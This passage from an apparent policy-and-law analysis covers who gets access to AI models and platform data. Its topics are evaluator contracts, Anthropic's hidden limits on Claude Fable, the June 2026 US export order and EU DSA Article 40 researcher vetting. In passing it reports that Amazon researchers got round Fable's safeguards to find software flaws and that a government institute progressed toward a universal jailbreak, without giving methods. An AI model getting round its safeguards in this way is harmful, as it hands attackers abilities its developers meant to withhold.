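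This is good evidence against immediate retaliation, but weaker evidence that METR's access was safe. The two publications were only 16 days apart, and Anthropic may have handed over the internal data before it read the October review. A company that wanted to punish an evaluator could also wait and not invite it back, which would leave the evaluator with no revocation to appeal. METR is also so well known that cutting it off would have caused a scandal, a protection that a lone artist with a $30 subscription doesn't have.

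Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, but readers can't check it without seeing the evidence. METR was at least able to tell them that Anthropic had redacted it.

### What a contract can protect

Control over publication and control over access are separate powers, and a contract needs to limit both. Under its terms for the three outside teams that studied Claude's usage data, Anthropic could not object to a finding on the grounds that it was embarrassing, but it could review findings for confidential information. That category is broad, because almost anything an evaluator learns inside a company could fall under it.

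OpenAI's terms for organizations in its vetted program for security work barely limit its control over access, because the company can end access whenever it decides that its business needs protecting. The terms were written for security firms rather than evaluators, but a similar clause in an evaluator's contract would be a serious weakness. A damning report can hurt a company's business, so the company could respond by ending the evaluator's access without breaking the contract.

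An evaluator could ask for a narrower clause. The company could still suspend access immediately for a security breach or a leak of confidential data, but it would have to name the breach in writing and could not treat the content of a finding as a breach. It would also have to let the evaluator finish tests already under way, unless continuing them was dangerous. The company could still decline to renew a critic's contract. The clause would have helped in a case like the New York team's, where the company objected to one tool and took away two others.

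## Access withdrawn from whole groups in June 2026

In June 2026 two large groups lost access to AI models, although nobody had accused them individually of wrongdoing. Anthropic weakened its newest model for people who develop large language models, at first without telling them. The US government then ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Ines Varga could cite her application form to contest a ban, but the form would not help her if she lost access because of her nationality.

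Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few security partners |
| June 10 | Researchers object to hidden limits on Fable; Anthropic agrees to make them visible |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
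| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce allows listed organizations to use Mythos; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |

### Limits that users could not see

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said Fable would pass three kinds of request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic also promised to tell users whenever this happened.

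The post did not mention a fourth restriction, which Anthropic described only in the model's system card, a 319-page technical report. Anthropic was limiting Fable's effectiveness on "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them, and users would not know when it did so, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the original text reproduced by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

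Nathan Lambert, who had most recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed the rule to anyone who read the whole system card, but it gave no notice in individual cases, so Lambert could not know whether the rule had ever weakened an answer to him.

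According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model. Suppose Fable normally solves 80% of coding tasks, and a researcher gives it 500, of which 50 concern training infrastructure. If the hidden limits cut its success on those 50 to 40%, its overall score falls to 76%, and the researcher publishes that as Fable's ability. If Fable had openly refused those tasks, the researcher would have known which 50 results to leave out.

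Anthropic limited Fable because it might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. Keeping the limits secret presumably made them harder to evade, much as refusing security researchers without giving reasons makes it harder for impostors to reapply. In this case, though, the secrecy also led to false research results.

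Anthropic changed the policy late on June 10. It told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The revised *System Card* (2026) recorded the change the next day. In Anthropic's apps, Fable now passes these requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. On the API, it blocks them by default and returns a reason category.

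The restriction stayed, but researchers now get notice and a coded reason. In the revised text, Anthropic says the filters should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it describes no appeal for researchers caught by mistake. It had announced trusted access programs for cybersecurity and biology, but none for this category.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, requiring a license before it could provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could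 not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Applicants whom Anthropic has refused could make a similar complaint about the company.

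The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, but that may not have been the only reason. According to an Axios report relayed in RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an unnamed official said the administration had already asked Anthropic to delay the release and the company had declined. The official also said the models had to stay restricted, perhaps for several weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. If that was the real condition, Anthropic could not have met it by fixing the safeguards. The lack of written reasons did practical harm because the company had to guess what would end the order.

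Anthropic maintained from the first evening that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail it had left out on June 12. Every other model it tested could write that code too. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

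This is fairly strong evidence that the reported technique was not dangerous, but officials who had just heard of a working bypass could reasonably have wondered whether it was the first part of something worse. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress in a brief test toward a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

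### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos to the organizations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but that Fable remained restricted. The list included major US companies and government agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce does not appear to have published criteria for inclusion or a way to apply, so a university left off the list would not have known whether officials had rejected it or never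 considered it.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Subscribers had been promised Fable at no extra cost from June 9 to June 22. They got about three and a half days, then another week in July during which Fable could take up at most half of their weekly usage. A student who had planned a study around the free period permanently lost part of that time.

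### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos returned, OpenAI announced that only a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name the partners, who numbered about 20. It said that it was acting at the administration's request, that it expected broader availability within weeks, and that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default".

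Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the Fable order amounted to the mandatory approval the president had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary review. OpenAI's consent to the limits on Sol was legally valid, but the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

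The Sol limits were less disruptive than the loss of Fable because researchers outside the approved group did not lose anything they had been using. But the limits were no easier to challenge. Excluded researchers had no published criteria to meet, and OpenAI could say that the government chose the partners, while the government could say that OpenAI had volunteered. Officials also take part in reviewing security researchers for Anthropic's highest access tier, which raises a similar problem.

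### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it needs a license for something it could previously export without one. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

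Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. He also cited a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot fits either provision. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access was not a release. The best reply is that users can distill a model by asking it enough questions, as Anthropic has often warned. But the rules exempt compiled software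 from this control even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it, so the mere possibility of distillation seems a weak basis for treating every answer as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. No court is known to have ruled on the question before Commerce lifted the controls. Mark and Scher had written in 2025 that no agency had the authority to run an approval system for AI models. Commerce imposed a license requirement nine months later, and it remains uncertain whether it had the authority to do so.

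### Who has a right to object

Constitutional due process applies when a government causes the loss of access, but not when a company closes an account. The Fifth Amendment governs federal orders like this one. Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the tests are much the same, including the balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge. Under either amendment, the person must first show a protected interest.

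The leading case is Board of Regents v. Roth (1972). David Roth taught at a public university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university declined to rehire him and gave no reason. The Supreme Court ruled that it didn't owe him a reason or a hearing, because a property interest requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope. Roth's contract entitled him to his job for that year but not for a second. Mark and Scher describe this part correctly, but they omit that Roth also claimed a loss of liberty, which the Court rejected partly because the university had made no charge that damaged his reputation. They also omit the companion case, Perry v. Sindermann (1972), in which the Court held that an unwritten understanding could create an entitlement if the institution had fostered it.

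A researcher with six months of model credits is somewhat like Roth midway through his one-year appointment, except that Roth's university had promised him the year, while AI companies reserve broad powers to withdraw a model or close an account. A court would probably find that most users can hope for continued access but are not entitled to it. A contract that guaranteed a named model for a fixed period would make a researcher's claim considerably stronger.

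Even that might not be enough, because the government sent its order to Anthropic, not to the users. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), officials stopped public payments to a nursing home, and residents who would have to move asked for a hearing. The Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. American users of Fable were in much the same position. Foreigners had a better argument, that the order was aimed at them. But the Court has held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights, so Varga could not make that argument from a university in Budapest. A Hungarian colleague in Boston could, but would still have to show an entitlement.

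Anthropic had the strongest claim because it owned the models and was already selling them lawfully. Mark and Scher expect a developer's interest to come mainly from a model's commercial value. The government could cite Buttfield v. Stranahan (1904), a case about imported tea in which the Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is weaker here because the order, in practice, also stopped sales to Americans.

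The developer therefore has the best case, but it also has reasons not to bring one. Anthropic needed the department's goodwill to get its models back, and it chose to negotiate. The known lawsuit came from a customer, the US company Legion LegalTech, which claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. A user who needed Fable in June could not have relied on a lawsuit to restore access in time.

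### What administrative law adds

Someone harmed by an arbitrary federal agency decision can usually ask a court to set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, without showing a constitutional entitlement. This would help a researcher, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the act's rules on procedure and court review.

Courts can still hear claims that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but the second kind is hard to win. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend trade restrictions on a Chinese clothing manufacturer, because the company had not shown a clear enough breach of the statute. Legion's court has to follow that decision. Even if the Harvard Law Review essay is right about what "release" means, Legion could lose because Commerce's mistake was not obvious enough.

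Commerce's regulations also generally let a person directly harmed by an export decision appeal to the department's Under Secretary, who must give reasons for the answer. But the rules require a decision only within a "reasonable" time, and an appeal does not automatically pause the restriction. The Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. Anthropic does not appear to have appealed, and a user might not count as directly harmed.

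Congress gave the order some scrutiny. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) shows that Lutnick received questions about it within a week. At a hearing in July, Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions beforehand and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Such scrutiny may discourage another hasty order, but it doesn't restore anyone's access.

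Independent scrutiny mattered especially here because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A California judge later found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling concerned the June order or proves anything about Commerce's motive. But judges disagreed even with a full record of the dispute, and outsiders had much less information in June.

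### Acting first and hearing objections later

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. A warning could also have tipped off attackers, as it could before a ban on a single account.

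Mark and Scher expect courts to accept this in a real emergency. They cite cases in which officials seized diseased food, collected taxes and took enemy property in wartime before any full hearing. The cases support them, but only if people can contest the loss in court afterwards, a condition that Mark and Scher don't spell out. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the Court let the city destroy, without a prior hearing, poultry that its inspectors considered rotten. It did so because the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit. The tax and wartime cases also involved a right to a later court challenge.

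Mark and Scher's account of a fourth case, Mackey v. Montrym (1979), needs a similar correction. They write that the Court let states suspend a driver's license "without a hearing". When a driver refused a breath test, Massachusetts suspended his license before hearing from him, but it offered a hearing immediately afterwards, and the Court relied on that offer in allowing the suspension.

Mark and Scher also suggest, from Bell v. Burson (1971), that an AI company might be entitled to a hearing on its fault before losing a license. In Bell, the Court required Georgia to give an uninsured driver a hearing before suspending his license after an accident, because Georgia's own law depended on who was likely to be liable. An order about a dangerous model doesn't depend on whether the developer did anything wrong, so the case helps Anthropic less than it seems to. Mark and Scher concede that it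 is unclear how far Bell extends.

Commerce could therefore defend acting on June 12 without a hearing, but keeping the order in place for the next 18 days is harder to defend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that switching off a model costs its users $20 million a day, and that a serious jailbreak would let attackers do $500 million of damage a day. Officials think there is a one in five chance that the jailbreak is serious, and that attackers could do half of the damage with other models. The order then prevents an expected $50 million of damage a day, well above its cost. A few days later, tests show that attackers could do 95% of the damage with other models. The order now prevents an expected $5 million of damage a day, less than it costs, so it should end even though the chance of a serious jailbreak hasn't changed.

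Commerce could have checked what Anthropic said about other models. Its own testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the expertise to run the Amazon prompts on several of them, which should have taken days at most. Anthropic reports that the center tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but doesn't say when the center concluded this. If the center knew this in the first week, Commerce needed a different justification for the remaining restriction and should have stated it.

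In Barry v. Barchi (1979), the Supreme Court treated delay as a defect in its own right. New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional, because the trainer could serve the whole penalty before anyone decided his appeal. Fable's users lost the model for slightly more than 15 days. An emergency order on a model should therefore expire after perhaps seven days unless officials renew it with written reasons, and a reviewer who did not sign the order should hear the developer within that time. Some of the reasons might have to stay secret, but officials could still tell the developer which safeguard they wanted fixed.

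Users also need some protection, though individual hearings for millions of people would be impractical. The June 26 list shows a more practical approach, since Commerce found it could safely let approved organizations and their foreign staff use Mythos. It could have offered universities the same arrangement for Fable, the more restricted version, starting with projects already under way. If even that was too risky, researchers at least needed to know whether the same system would come back. The Fable that returned on July 1 had a new filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, so a researcher who had run half of an experiment before June 12 could not simply run the other half in July and combine the results.

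## The EU law that gives access decisions to regulators

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, lets a regulator require a large online platform to give a researcher data that the platform would rather keep private. The regulator has to apply published criteria, meet a deadline and explain a refusal. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Facebook each decided for themselves who could study their products, and the US Commerce Department published no criteria when it chose who could use Mythos. Some reformers want public vetting like the EU's in the US too.

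As written, this procedure is much fairer than any the companies offer. But by mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after applications opened, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

### Who can ask, and for what

Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. To qualify, a service needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There are now 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

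Researchers who want non-public data apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the act, under Article 40(4). If the regulator approves them, they become "vetted researchers" for the project they proposed. Researchers who want data that anyone can see on the service apply to the platform itself under Article 40(12).

On either route, the research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. Vetted researchers may also study whether a platform's measures against these risks work. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Great Data Standoff* that the act gives examples of systemic risk but no clear definition. Hate speech, for instance, could fall under almost every category. This breadth allows many projects to qualify, but it also makes it hard for applicants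 to know whether they have made a strong enough case that theirs does.

Applicants also have to specify the data they want without being able to see what the platform holds. Platforms must therefore publish catalogs of their data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS described these catalogs in September as underdeveloped and superficial. Applicants may request data that a catalog leaves out, but they have to guess that it exists.

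### From application to access

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure for non-public data. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect that October.

A researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the platform's home country or to the one in their own. Only the platform's home regulator can decide. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Article 40(8) of the DSA sets seven conditions. The researcher must:

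- belong to a research organization, such as a university;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the project;
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate;
- use the data to study systemic risks or the measures against them;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

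The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide. It may consult outside experts, who must declare that they have no ties to the platform or the applicants. If the regulator needs longer, it has to tell the researcher why and give a new date.

If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that states when access must start and end and how the platform must provide the data. For example, the researcher might be able to download ordinary data but have to analyze sensitive data on a secure system that the data never leaves.

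The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. The DSA lets it do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, such as different data or a different way of providing the data requested.

The regulator has another 15 days to decide. If the platform argues that it lacks the data, the regulator considers whether the platform has supported this claim and whether the problem is permanent. If the platform argues that access would be dangerous, the regulator considers how likely and severe the harm is, and how far the planned safeguards would reduce it. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. For example, TikTok could ask that researchers study its moderation rules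 on a secure system, but it could not withhold the rules just because they would interest a competitor.

A platform that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, extendable with reasons |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
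| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days at most |
| Platform gives access | The date in the regulator's request |

If everyone takes the full time allowed, these steps take about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months. That excludes public holidays, extensions, lawsuits and the time the platform gets to deliver the data.

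Once access begins, the platform can't add its own conditions on storing or deleting the data, or stop researchers from using standard analytical tools, if doing so could hinder the research. Any such limit has to be in the regulator's request. An evaluator working under contract with an AI company has to negotiate for this kind of protection.

### A refusal with five reasons

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened to one of the first applications in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they could not collect reliably, and for non-public data such as user-reported content and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

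They applied to the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. On February 19, 2026, close to the 80-day limit, the Irish regulator rejected the application. It found that they had failed five of the seven conditions because they had not proved their status as researchers, shown enough independence from commercial interests, demonstrated adequate security, justified the data and time frames, or explained what they would publish and how that would fit with data protection.

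These reasons are far more useful than OpenAI's message telling a security researcher that they either could not be verified or were ineligible, because the team could see what to fix. Some of the fixes were simple. For example, both universities employed their researchers full-time, but the documents proving this were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like one for a research grant, but concluded that it was a legal procedure with a much higher burden of proof. They had also applied before much of the official guidance came out. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, and they still failed on five points. A researcher without that experience would probably do no better.

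The regulator might have avoided part of this. Irish law lets it ask an applicant for more information at any time before it decides, according to the Law Reform Commission's official updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). Goanta and Iamnitchi don't mention receiving such a request. If the regulator never asked for a translation, the team waited 16 weeks to learn about a problem that one email could have solved. Bruns reports that regulators now go through several rounds of questions with applicants, so they may have improved since then.

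### Where a refused researcher can go

The delegated act provides no appeal for refused researchers. Only the platform can request mediation, and the researcher can take part only if the regulator invites them. The regulator and the platform could therefore agree to narrow a request without the researcher's involvement.

A researcher who is refused access has to rely on the law of the platform's home country. The Dutch team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply. But the Dutch regulator had given only a non-binding opinion, so there was no Dutch decision to challenge, and any challenge had to be brought under Irish law.

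Judicial review in the Irish High Court is the general remedy against an Irish public body. The court examines whether the body acted lawfully and fairly, and does not usually decide whether the application should have been approved. A researcher who won would therefore normally get a new decision instead of the data. Applicants generally have three months to start a case, and the loser may have to pay the other side's costs.

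Platforms can go to court too. A law firm's note on Mondaq advises that they may need to use the appeal routes in the Irish Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits, if they think a researcher is entitled to no data at all. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the platforms' large legal teams with the small, fragmented ones at universities.

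Most refused researchers can realistically only correct the application and resubmit it. This is reasonable if a translation was missing, but it is a poor remedy when the researcher thinks the regulator misunderstood what a systemic risk is, because the same regulator will decide again and may take another 80 working days.

### Ending access during a project

Article 40(10) covers ending a researcher's access before the agreed date. The regulator that approved the researcher investigates, either on its own initiative or based on information from others. It must end access if it finds that the researcher "no longer meets the conditions set out in paragraph 8", which are the seven conditions for approval. It must first let the researcher "react to the findings of its investigation" and to its plan to end access, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

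A researcher might fail the conditions by storing personal data on an unprotected laptop, taking money from the platform's competitor or moving to a job outside research. Publishing an embarrassing result is not a ground for revoking access. The platform can report a researcher, but the regulator decides the case. To remove the New York University team under such a rule, Facebook would have had to persuade a regulator that the team had broken a condition.

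The right to respond before losing access is stronger than anything OpenAI or Anthropic offers a banned user. The response would also be much easier to write, because the researcher would know what the regulator had found.

Article 40(10) sets no deadline for the investigation, so a researcher could work under suspicion for months. It also doesn't mention temporary suspension. If a vetted researcher's password leaked and strangers were copying private messages, the regulator would need to cut off access the same day and hear the researcher later. The regulator could prepare by including emergency terms in the original request, where it sets the security conditions. Nobody is known to have tested Article 40(10), because regulators had not approved anyone whose access they could end.

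### Public data, where platforms decide

For public data, the platform being studied, rather than a regulator, still decides who gets access. Applicants have to meet only four of the seven conditions: independence, disclosure of funding, data security and proportionality. They don't need a university post, so staff of nonprofit groups can apply, according to *Researchers' access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from Romania's regulator, ANCOM. The delegated act's deadlines and duty to give reasons don't cover these applications. Article 40(12) requires only that platforms give access "without undue delay".

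The results resemble those at AI companies. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarizes earlier evidence, including a European Commission report, that researchers faced inconsistent vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. When platforms gave a reason, they often argued that the project was not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. Some platforms also required researchers to submit drafts before publication. One researcher interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) had used earlier versions of Twitter's API, but their application under the DSA failed.

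Burnat and Davidson compiled publicly documented outcomes of applications from 2023 and 2024 and found that about 34% succeeded. Most of the others failed because of "scope concerns". They warn that their evidence is incomplete and not a random sample, and call the figure an indicative estimate, not an approval rate.

The figure needs even more caution as evidence about Article 40, because it may describe a voluntary program. It appears in a discussion of Reddit's research program, and the DSA's rules for very large platforms did not apply to Reddit in those years.

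The bias could run in either direction. Suppose a platform approves 60 of every 100 applications, but refused applicants are three times as likely to make the outcome public. The public record would then show 120 refusals for every 60 approvals, an apparent approval rate of 33%. If approved researchers are instead twice as likely to leave a public record, because they name their data source in published papers, a true approval rate of about 20% would look like 34%.

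Approval doesn't guarantee useful data either. Bekavac and Mayer set up artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok during two election campaigns and recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to them. They then looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research tools, and up to about half were missing. For one Instagram post, the platform sent 236 pieces of information to an ordinary user's browser, but researchers could get only 100 through Meta's programming interface. A count of approvals would not reveal that a company had withheld much of what approved researchers need.

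### Fines and a court order

National regulators decide on individual applications for non-public data, but the Commission enforces the platforms' duty to provide access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million. The fine covered X's misleading verification badges and its archive of advertisements as well as researchers' access to data, though Bekavac and Mayer describe it as a fine for failing to give researchers enough access. The Commission objected that X's terms barred researchers from scraping public data and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

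The Commission's reasons became public on January 28, 2026, when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in Washington posted a partly redacted copy of the decision and presented it as proof of secret censorship (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The document was useful to researchers because it showed how the Commission interprets their rights. Digital Watch, in *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, interprets the decision as limiting how far platforms can restrict researchers.

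The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke Article 40(12) through burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. It accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress without fining it.

A fine may make a platform treat future applicants better, but it doesn't give a refused researcher any data. Fines also take a long time, as in the case against X, which the Commission opened in December 2023 and took two years to decide.

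A national court can act faster. In February 2025 a court in Berlin ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International immediate access to public data about the German election later that month. The case suggested that researchers could enforce Article 40(12) without waiting for the Commission. But the order was provisional and X contested it, so it is a weak precedent. Pierri and colleagues also report that some platforms had hinted at suing researchers and campaign groups.

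### How many requests have succeeded?

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by May 19, 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) said that no researcher had yet obtained access.

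Four months later, regulators had not approved any of the 49 applications, according to Bruns's notes. The standard 80 working days had run out for all of them by then, so each applicant who had not withdrawn should have received a refusal or a notice of delay.

The Dutch team's case is one refusal, but no total appears to be public. Bruns also cites a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin as showing that many applications under Article 40 have failed or are still pending, but this seems to include requests for public data as well. The lack of a total is partly because the delegated act requires regulators to publish on the portal an overview of each request they send to a platform, but not of the applications they refuse.

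### Does the procedure replace refusal with delay?

A skeptic could argue that the EU has only replaced unexplained refusals by platforms with months of waiting for a regulator, which explains its decision in full at the end. On this view, researchers still get no data and have to do far more paperwork.

The record so far supports much of this. Goanta and colleagues warned in 2025 that applications could overwhelm the Irish and Dutch regulators. Pierri and colleagues expected the first requests to be slow, partly because researchers, regulators and university data protection officers were used to different standards. They also wrote that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help an application requires. If Ines Varga spent eight months of her two-year contract on the procedure, a third of it would be gone before she saw any data.

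But researchers who applied directly to platforms also waited weeks or months, and then often got no explanation. A fairer comparison would include what researchers gain from the extra wait.

Suppose a platform answers in one month, never explains its refusals and approves one application in three. If earlier refusals don't change the odds, a researcher who keeps applying gets access after three months on average. Now suppose a regulator takes four months and also approves one in three at first, but explains each refusal so well that everyone succeeds on the second attempt. Even so, the average wait is about 6.7 months, more than twice as long as with the platform.

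The comparison changes if the platform has a fixed objection that it never reveals. The same third of researchers still get in after a month, but the rest never do, however often they apply. Under the regulator, everyone has access within eight months. Reasons are therefore worth a long wait when applicants could correct a fault but would not have guessed it.

The Dutch team's refusal fits this second description fairly well. The team had been confident about its application and could correct at least some of the problems. A platform that reads "systemic risk" narrowly would probably reject the same project every time. This is a good reason to prefer the regulator, but it will remain theoretical until somebody corrects an application and gets the data.

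Some of the delay is also avoidable. Regulators could check within two weeks whether an application is complete and in the right language, and leave the harder questions for later. Pierri and colleagues recommend sorting datasets by sensitivity and using standard agreements for each kind, so that regulators and universities don't have to negotiate every safeguard from scratch. Neither change would weaken the vetting. A harder problem is that the delegated act requires only an explanation and a new date when a regulator misses its deadline.

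Even a regulator that meets its deadlines is too slow for research on a current event. A team that applied on the day an election campaign began would still be waiting long after the vote. The EU would need an emergency route for such cases, perhaps limited to researchers whom a regulator had already vetted for an earlier project.

### What the law covers at ChatGPT

In December 2025, Pierri and colleagues called AI chatbots a blind spot in the DSA and urged the EU to address it. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The DSA has no category for AI models, but it defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT's search function does that.

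The duty to share data with researchers does not apply yet. A newly designated service has four months to comply, which fits the January 2027 deadline that Slaughter and May give. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) reported an earlier deadline, the end of November. The Irish regulator will handle applications for ChatGPT's non-public data.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duty will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) states that it applies to the search function, which has 159.1 million users but accounts for only part of ChatGPT's use. If a student asks ChatGPT for today's news and it searches the web, the exchange is presumably covered. If the student then asks for advice about an eating disorder and the model answers from its training alone, OpenAI could argue that no search took place. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect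 many such questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

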